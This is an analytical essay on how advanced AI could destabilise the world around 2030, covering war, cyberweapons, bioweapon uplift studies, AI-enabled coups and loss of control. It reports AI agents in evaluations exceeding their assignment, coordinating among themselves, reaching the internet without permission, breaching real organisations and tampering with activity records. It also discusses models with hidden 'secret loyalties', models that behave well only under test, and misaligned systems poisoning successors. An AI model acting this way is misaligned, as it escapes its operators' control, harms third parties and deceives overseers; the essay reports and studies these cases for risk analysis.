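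Most weapons can't emerge suddenly. A superb drone design gives no military advantage until factories have built a great many drones, and even an industrial explosion would take years to get going and would be visible to foreign satellites. That gives rivals time to copy the weapon, build defences or attack.

Cyberweapons are the exception because they are software. So far, states have used them mostly for limited, tactical purposes. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what an operation will do, complicated secrecy rules, and a shortage of experts who can carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will greatly expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by easing that shortage.

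The difficulty of predicting effects may be harder to remove. A general who doesn't know whether a cyberattack will disable a power grid for an hour or a month would be reckless to stake a war on the attack. But unreliable cyberweapons could make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They add that governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Japan faced the same problem in 1904. A state that demonstrated its best cyberweapon to impress a rival would show the rival which vulnerability to patch.

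### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence requires a state to be able to hit back after a surprise attack. The main nuclear powers therefore keep missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, or on mobile launchers, which are hard to track. Aschenbrenner worries, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, that superintelligence could locate these forces and build defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived the attack.

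Most outside estimates put China's arsenal at somewhat more than 600 nuclear warheads. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of 600 warheads would leave six, enough to kill millions of people. If missile defences then stopped 90 per cent of the remaining warheads, the expected number getting through would be 0.6. Better detection and better defences are therefore much more threatening together than either would be alone. But the attacking leader would have to believe both percentages without having tested either in a real war, and be willing to lose a city or two if they were slightly wrong.

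Fearon has since taken the sceptical side in this debate. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI can help with hiding as well as finding. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the contests that AI could change. Its advice to the American military includes using AI for deception. A few thousand convincing decoy launchers would be an inexpensive way to make a 99 per cent estimate unreliable.

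The sceptics seem right about the near future, since finding every submarine in an ocean depends on physics and sensors as well as intelligence. Nobody can say much about what a mature superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare such predictions to gorillas' attempts to work out how humans might defeat them.

Fear could make war more likely even if deterrence still worked. A government that suspected its missiles had become vulnerable might plan to launch them at the first warning of an attack. Each side would then be like Fearon's two gunslingers, who would both rather live in peace than fight but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Fearon stresses that this happens only when attacking first improves the odds of winning. If a technology only made wars more likely to end in total victory or defeat instead of stalemate, it could make war *less* likely, since states care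 most about survival.

Governments might also automate their launch decisions to gain time. Several have promised not to, but the Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation could reduce the risk of a launch ordered out of fear, but the system could also miss something that any person would notice, and an enemy might find a way to trick it.

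### Would anyone start a preventive war over AI?

A preventive war against a rival building superintelligence is hard to time. Early on, an attack is nearly suicidal because the rival's nuclear weapons still work. Once there is a superintelligence that could neutralise nuclear weapons, the rival already has it, and an attack comes too late.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, gives further reasons for doubt. Its title refers to three dangers of a race between the United States and China: that the other side wins, that the race starts a war, and that both lose control of AI. On war, Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that most policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country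 for doing something that looks harmless.

They still take the danger seriously, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might risk it again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But a government that had spent years dismissing that possibility would then have perhaps a few months to change its mind and choose a response, with little practice at doing either.

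Aschenbrenner paid too little attention to this problem. He wanted the United States to win the race, then use its lead to take extra care over safety and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would let this happen. The plan works only if China doesn't attack while the United States is pulling ahead, and then either accepts American terms or loses its regime without intolerable harm to everyone else.

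China may not be racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of this aim in its public statements or behaviour. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips.

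In the theory, the state that is falling behind attacks, and a country that doesn't race to develop AI is more likely to fall behind. The Chinese government doesn't appear to believe a decisive shift in power is coming, which protects the peace for now, but a few months of startling AI progress could change that belief.

Taiwan makes the situation worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A blockade or invasion would interrupt the supply of chips to American companies. Chinese leaders might see this as a less dangerous way to slow a rival than a strike on American soil, but it might also start a war with the United States.

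None of this gives a probability, so Clauset's estimate of 5 to 6 per cent per decade for a war on the scale of the Second World War is still a reasonable starting point. The reason to raise it is that AI could shift power faster than industrial growth ever did. Commitment problems alone don't justify raising it, because Clauset's data already include wars that shifts in power helped to cause.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

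Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the peace by preventing anyone from gaining a decisive lead. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The United States, China and perhaps Russia would each threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as hacking into a training run to ruin the resulting model. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, for instance on the power stations that supply a data centre, and finally to missile strikes on the data centre itself. Each state would expect to lose its investment if it went too far, so it would hold back. In the two-period example, MAIM would keep the declining state's chance of winning close to 0.8.

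Sabotage should be feasible for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI progress to make MAIM's threat of sabotage work. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this concern and reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but MAIM still requires well-timed sabotage. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the AI improves on the same chips in the same buildings, so satellite images would show nothing new and a rival would need spies inside the company.

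Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as the trigger for an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. The worked example by Chan and colleagues supports this answer, since its speed-up takes more than a year.

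The trigger is also weak because AI may take over research gradually, without ever reaching a point that everyone recognises as full autonomy. AI already leads a growing share of the research at Anthropic. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague thresholds by pointing out that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that no rival has tested the exact threshold. But a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while nobody outside the company may notice when the last human researcher stops making decisions.

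The most serious worry is escalation. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival sabotages, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if protection made AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. However, an AI company that leaves itself open to Chinese or American intelligence may also be open to criminals.

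MAIM is weaker than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait in peacetime. Under MAIM, a state has to strike *before* its rival succeeds, based on its own guess about how close success is. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

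MAIM's proponents claim only that it might hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states work out a better arrangement. They are probably right that governments will spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone calls it a strategy. If so, agreeing in advance on what the early steps mean could stop some of them from escalating to missile strikes.

### Wars that begin outside the great powers

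Most writing on AI and war concerns the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) argues that this focus neglects civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since records began in 1946.

They describe three ways such wars could draw in the great powers. The most direct is that great powers back opposite sides and then can't withdraw. During the Cold War, a patron could restrain its client, deny its own involvement and take hours over a decision. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could remove some of those options. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan's civil war, with Russian and American naval forces operating nearby.

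Small wars can also do damage gradually. They produce disinformation and lead governments to switch patrons, which makes the great powers trust each other less before any crisis starts. They are also testing grounds for military AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and each new weapon that works in the field gives other states a reason to develop their own faster.

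For the direct route, they multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join in, the chance that the war then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. They judge that AI may make great powers more likely to join in and wars more likely to escalate, and that it may weaken efforts at restraint. They don't estimate how large these effects are, and they warn that even "highly likely" in their paper refers only to the direction of a change.

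The main evidence against them is that no proxy war in the Cold War turned into a war between great powers. They attribute this to successful, "sometimes barely successful", management of a constant danger. The claim also depends on how a great power is defined, because the Korean War escalated into direct fighting between American and Chinese armies from 1950 to 1953. That war stayed limited even though hundreds of thousands of soldiers died and one side had nuclear weapons.

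Kempkey and colleagues also argue that small wars make terrorists more dangerous, because fighters learn practical skills they couldn't get from a chatbot. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Investigators later looked into reports that people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that desperate combatants would deploy AI systems they can't control, though they say this is the most speculative part of the paper. All these effects depend on advanced AI reaching small states and armed groups.

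### What could keep the peace

If advanced AI spreads quickly between the great powers, no state gets far enough ahead to frighten the others. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Espionage could shorten that gap further. But an intelligence explosion would make each month of lead matter more. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the present rate. The same leaks that reassure a great power would also arm the groups that Kempkey and colleagues worry about.

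Better defences would help without this drawback. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that rivals might attack to prevent it. But they say that advances in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at RAND, base a strategy called "AGI Rideout" on this idea. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produced, instead of doing whatever it takes to reach AGI first. A country that expects to survive coming second has much less reason to start a war, though it would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

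Verification directly addresses the commitment problem, since a state can trust a promise more if it can check it. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that reports where chips are. Such checks may not work for ever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which inspectors couldn't track. But they also raise the possibility that AGI itself could enable states to make binding commitments. That would remove the problem, but only after the most dangerous period of the shift in power.

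The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement calls the exchange the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next one is due by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, much as the hotline installed after the Cuban missile crisis let leaders explain themselves quickly. It can't reassure a government that fears what its rival will be able to do in three years, because that would take an agreement on limits and a way to check compliance.

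## New weapons, seizures of power and loss of control over AI

An agreement between the United States and China would do little to stop a terrorist with an engineered virus, a president who refuses to leave office, or an AI system that its operators no longer control. In the past, harm on that scale required many skilled people, some of whom refused, leaked the plan or made mistakes, but AI could do much of their work.

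### Cheaper means of mass harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly through luck. Few cities would have survived the twentieth century if anyone could have made an atomic bomb in a kitchen. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large industrial plants, but the physicists of the 1930s had no way of knowing that they would.

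Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in specific ways. At present, police can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and states can't reliably cooperate against shared dangers. Among billions of people, a few will also always be willing to use a terrible weapon, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. That share is between the death tolls of the Black Death and the wars of the Three Kingdoms, which killed a larger part of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable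 to be confident that it is false.

A technology explosion would raise the danger even if no single invention were riskier than before, because people would invent more things in the same time. Suppose a century of invention at the present pace carried a 10 per cent chance of producing a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. An ordinary decade would then carry a chance of about 1 per cent, and a decade with a century's worth of progress would carry a 10 per cent chance.

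AI could also put existing dangers within reach of more people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people have the skill to start a deadly epidemic and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish would be 0.01, so probably nobody. If AI raised the number of people with the skill to 10 million, the expected number would be 10, a thousandfold increase without anyone becoming more malicious. This calculation assumes that trained scientists are as likely as everyone else to want to start an epidemic, which may not be true.

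Lack of skill has protected people before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. It tried several times to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but apparently harmed nobody with them. It later killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can replace such skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also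 use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to pick, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, but this fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied success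 at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable most beginners to do the virology work, but only weak evidence against a smaller benefit. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the nine people who succeeded hadn't shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

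Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found those with AI about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

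One explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the feel for an experiment that people get only from doing it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands. If tacit knowledge were the only barrier, a better chatbot wouldn't remove it.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, also noticed this and told Hindustan Times that the answers "looked plausible but were wrong", and a beginner can't tell such answers from correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Developers are correcting this fault quickly, so the trial is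 already a poor guide to how much current models can help a beginner, and nobody appears to have repeated it with them.

The need for laboratory skill will probably remain a barrier for longer. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that even professional researchers get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. Automated laboratories might eventually lower that barrier too. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms OpenAI's GPT-6.2 could carry out by itself. This is the right question to test, although a simulation leaves out problems such as spilled samples and broken equipment.

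### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats the models as High in biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical, the top of its scale.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which concerns a model for biology and drug development. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights, or internal parameters, as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, compared with 29.2 per cent and 63.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still rates the biological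 risk as High, trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and supplies it only to organisations it has approved.

Since the weights are the same, much of the difference comes from restrictions that OpenAI can loosen or tighten at will. These protect the public as long as OpenAI controls the model, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove the restrictions.

Anthropic distinguishes between help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with creating new ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it came to the same conclusion about the stronger Claude Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, noted that the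 assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Expert trials are slow, so they may fall behind if new models arrive every few weeks.

Companies also set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous edition. Such changes may be justified, but they make it harder to compare ratings from one year to the next.

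Trained biologists may be a greater worry than beginners. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trained biologist already knows how to run an experiment and can spot and ignore bad advice, so Hong and colleagues' result is little guide to how much AI would help one. AI agents acting alone are a more distant concern. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an agent having started a biological weapons project by itself.

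### Vaccines and software patches

Cheaper weapons matter less if defences improve just as fast. Chan and colleagues argue that the balance between attack and defence depends on how much of the defence is physical. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while factories have to make a vaccine and nurses have to give it to people one at a time.

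Design took up little of the time needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months, although AI might also have helped shorten the trials or the manufacturing.

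The need for materials, equipment and laboratory time slows attackers too, at least until they release something, and each purchase gives somebody a chance to notice. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. According to the same article, RAND researchers warn that no single safeguard is enough and recommend restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening orders, watching for misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks.

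These measures take years to build. If AI that can help with biological weapons spreads before the screening works, there could be a dangerous period even if defence catches up later.

Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack more easily in software. The same AI that finds a flaw in a program can help repair it, and the repair can spread over the internet within hours. The weak point is how slowly human organisations install repairs. A hospital may take months to install one that AI wrote in minutes, because someone has to check that it won't switch off the scanners. OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in cybersecurity, so hospitals can't count on having years to speed up this process. Many hospitals and town councils won't keep up with attackers, though large technology companies probably will.

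An engineered epidemic is the easiest way to imagine the death rate in the 2030s approaching that of the Black Death. It would not require an army or explosive industrial growth. There is no evidence yet that AI has made such an attack possible for an ordinary person.

### Taking power without followers

A coup normally needs many people to surround the parliament, arrest the opposition and run the ministries, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders held back, and enough legislators reached the chamber to vote to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it.

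In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson and his co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. They describe three ways it could happen.

The most open way to seize power is for military and political leaders to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. The people who might have refused an illegal order would no longer hold those jobs. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and the government depended on them to turn up for work. With an AI system, a small technical staff could monitor every citizen's messages.

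A plotter inside an AI company could instead build systems with a *secret loyalty*. These systems would pass their tests, work normally in the army or the civil service, and later help the plotter seize power. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, such a loyalty could spread to later systems without anyone planting it again.

A few senior people could also keep the best AI for themselves. They could use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain more and more power until they were ready to act. An intelligence explosion would matter most here, because a few months' exclusive access could put them far ahead of everyone else, including the rest of their own government. Any of these advantages might lead to a sudden military coup. An elected leader might also use them to dismantle checks on power gradually, or a private group might build its own armed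 forces.

No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for concern rests on history and on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. The history is fairly strong evidence that human refusal matters, both in coups and in other crises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer aboard a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. The captain wrongly believed that war had begun, and Arkhipov persuaded him not to fire a nuclear torpedo. An AI system built to carry out orders promptly might not have objected.

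Sceptics can reply that armies won't hand over their weapons to AI quickly. Robot soldiers need factories, and Binder estimates that an industrial explosion would take years to reach full speed even after AGI. Legislators would have plenty of time to notice a robot army being built and object. This is a good reason to doubt a coup by robots around 2030. The argument is weaker for officials, analysts and censors, who work at computers and whom AI could replace much earlier. Persuasion and hacking don't need robots either, and a government afraid of losing a war might automate its army in a hurry.

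Companies already train AI models to turn down harmful requests, so a model might refuse to help with a coup. That would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, but the model would have to refuse even the company that developed it. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a legitimate product, but it shows how easily a developer can change what a model is willing to do without retraining it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules against helping with coups that also apply to the people who run AI companies. They want auditors to search models for secret loyalties, and companies to share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to publish principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt every supplier or risk exposure if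 someone compared how the suppliers' systems behaved.

Chan and colleagues add that governments could require their AI systems to follow the law, and that citizens should get timely access to AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful acts. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries.

These proposals conflict with the precautions against weapons. Giving more people access to the best AI makes a coup harder, but it also makes misuse easier. Sharing models with their safeguards intact avoids part of the conflict. For example, a parliamentary committee could use the best available model to examine the executive's decisions without being able to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse requests about viruses. Government supervision also carries risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow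 AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

A successful seizure of power might not add much to historical measures of volatility, since it would count as one fallen government, perhaps with few deaths. The country could then be unusually stable, because a ruler who doesn't need soldiers or officials has less reason to fear them. It would still be one of the worst outcomes of the period, and possibly one of the longest lasting.

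### When people leave the research process

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators can't stop or reverse. Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research makes this more likely, because people lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. A researcher who only approves a summary of the results has one chance to notice a problem, instead of the many that come with writing the code and running the experiment, and after a few years may no longer be able to recognize one. Researchers also check work at human speed, so they would leave more of it unread as AI produced more.

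Companies already use AI to check AI, but Chan and colleagues call doing this reliably an unsolved problem. A checker built from the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots. They worry most about a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from its operators') that helps develop its successor and "poisons" the work so that the successor shares its aims. People might then rely on the successor to check the next generation.

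AI companies don't consider their present models very dangerous in this respect. Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and finds that the model isn't close to replacing the company's research scientists. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra.

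Anthropic also lists ways in which its assessment could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger. These are serious limitations. For example, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same reassuring results as one that always behaves well. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This could be a useful second opinion, but its value depends on whether Claude, the system being assessed, can be trusted.

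### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working on cybersecurity evaluations and were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents went beyond their assignment, coordinated on a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity.

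In their *Brief independent investigation* (2026) for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them rather than to steal the answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. It moved to contain them the same day. A week's delay would matter more during an intelligence explosion.

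Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first in April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber tests.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company can fail to contain its agents, that hundreds of agents can cooperate without anyone telling them to, and that agents sometimes try to hide what they have done. Before 2026, sceptics could fairly call these possibilities speculative.

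The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The known harm was a break-in at one company. Trying to learn how a test works is much less extreme than trying to take over a country, and agents on a hacking test were already looking for computers to attack. Chan and colleagues suggest a future danger that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to remove. Their extreme case is human extinction, which requires several further steps that nobody has observed.

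The agents broke into a real company because private information looked useful for their task, not because they hated people or had a long-term plan. Money and computing power are useful for almost any task, so more capable agents with longer assignments might try to acquire them for equally ordinary reasons. Whether they would succeed depends partly on monitoring, which AI can also improve, so greater ability doesn't automatically favour runaway agents.

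### From an epidemic to a takeover

A disaster of one kind can create the conditions for another. For example, Bostrom argues that if small groups could ever destroy cities by themselves, preventing them from doing so might require surveillance of nearly everyone. He recognises that a government could abuse such a system. It would also be very useful to someone planning a coup.

Suppose that in 2031 a small group with some training in biology releases an engineered virus, and several million people die before vaccines arrive. Voters demand protection, and one government gives an AI system access to everyone's messages and purchases to find the next attacker. The government keeps the details secret so that attackers can't evade the system. A few dozen people now supervise work that once took a secret police force of tens of thousands.

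A national election is due during the second wave. Dozens of countries postponed elections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and most held them later, partly because officials, judges and opposition parties insisted. In this scenario, the president postpones the vote twice. AI has replaced many of the officials who might have leaked a document or refused an order, and the surveillance system identifies most of those who try. Fearing leaks, he also dismisses the outside auditors who test the system for hidden aims, so nobody is left to check whether it has any. The president can't easily switch it off, because his power now depends on the work it does.

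Several things could interrupt this sequence. A DNA supplier might refuse the group's order, or the army might side with the courts. A legislature with its own auditors and an independent AI system could challenge the second postponement. It would need to obtain both before the epidemic, because a president who was already dismissing auditors probably wouldn't grant them.

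## Whether the dates point to 2030

Most AI forecasts give a year for a single event, but Aschenbrenner's volatile period would follow several events that could be years apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, defines the early ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next event is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

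An intelligence explosion could start before the second milestone if partly automated research sped up progress enough. It could also fail to start after that milestone if ideas became too hard to find. Superintelligence would come later still. Robot factories and most new weapons would come last because they take time to build, although an engineered epidemic or a large cyberattack could happen before any of these developments. A forecast that AI will write all of a company's code by 2028 could therefore be right even if 2030 is quiet.

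### Aschenbrenner's schedule so far

Aschenbrenner's slower schedule starts with AI making research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026/27. The best evidence on this stage is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

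That fits Aschenbrenner's schedule and may even be ahead of it. He was writing mainly about better algorithms, while METR measured overall capabilities, which also depend on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

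However, outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, a doubled pace at one company doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself.

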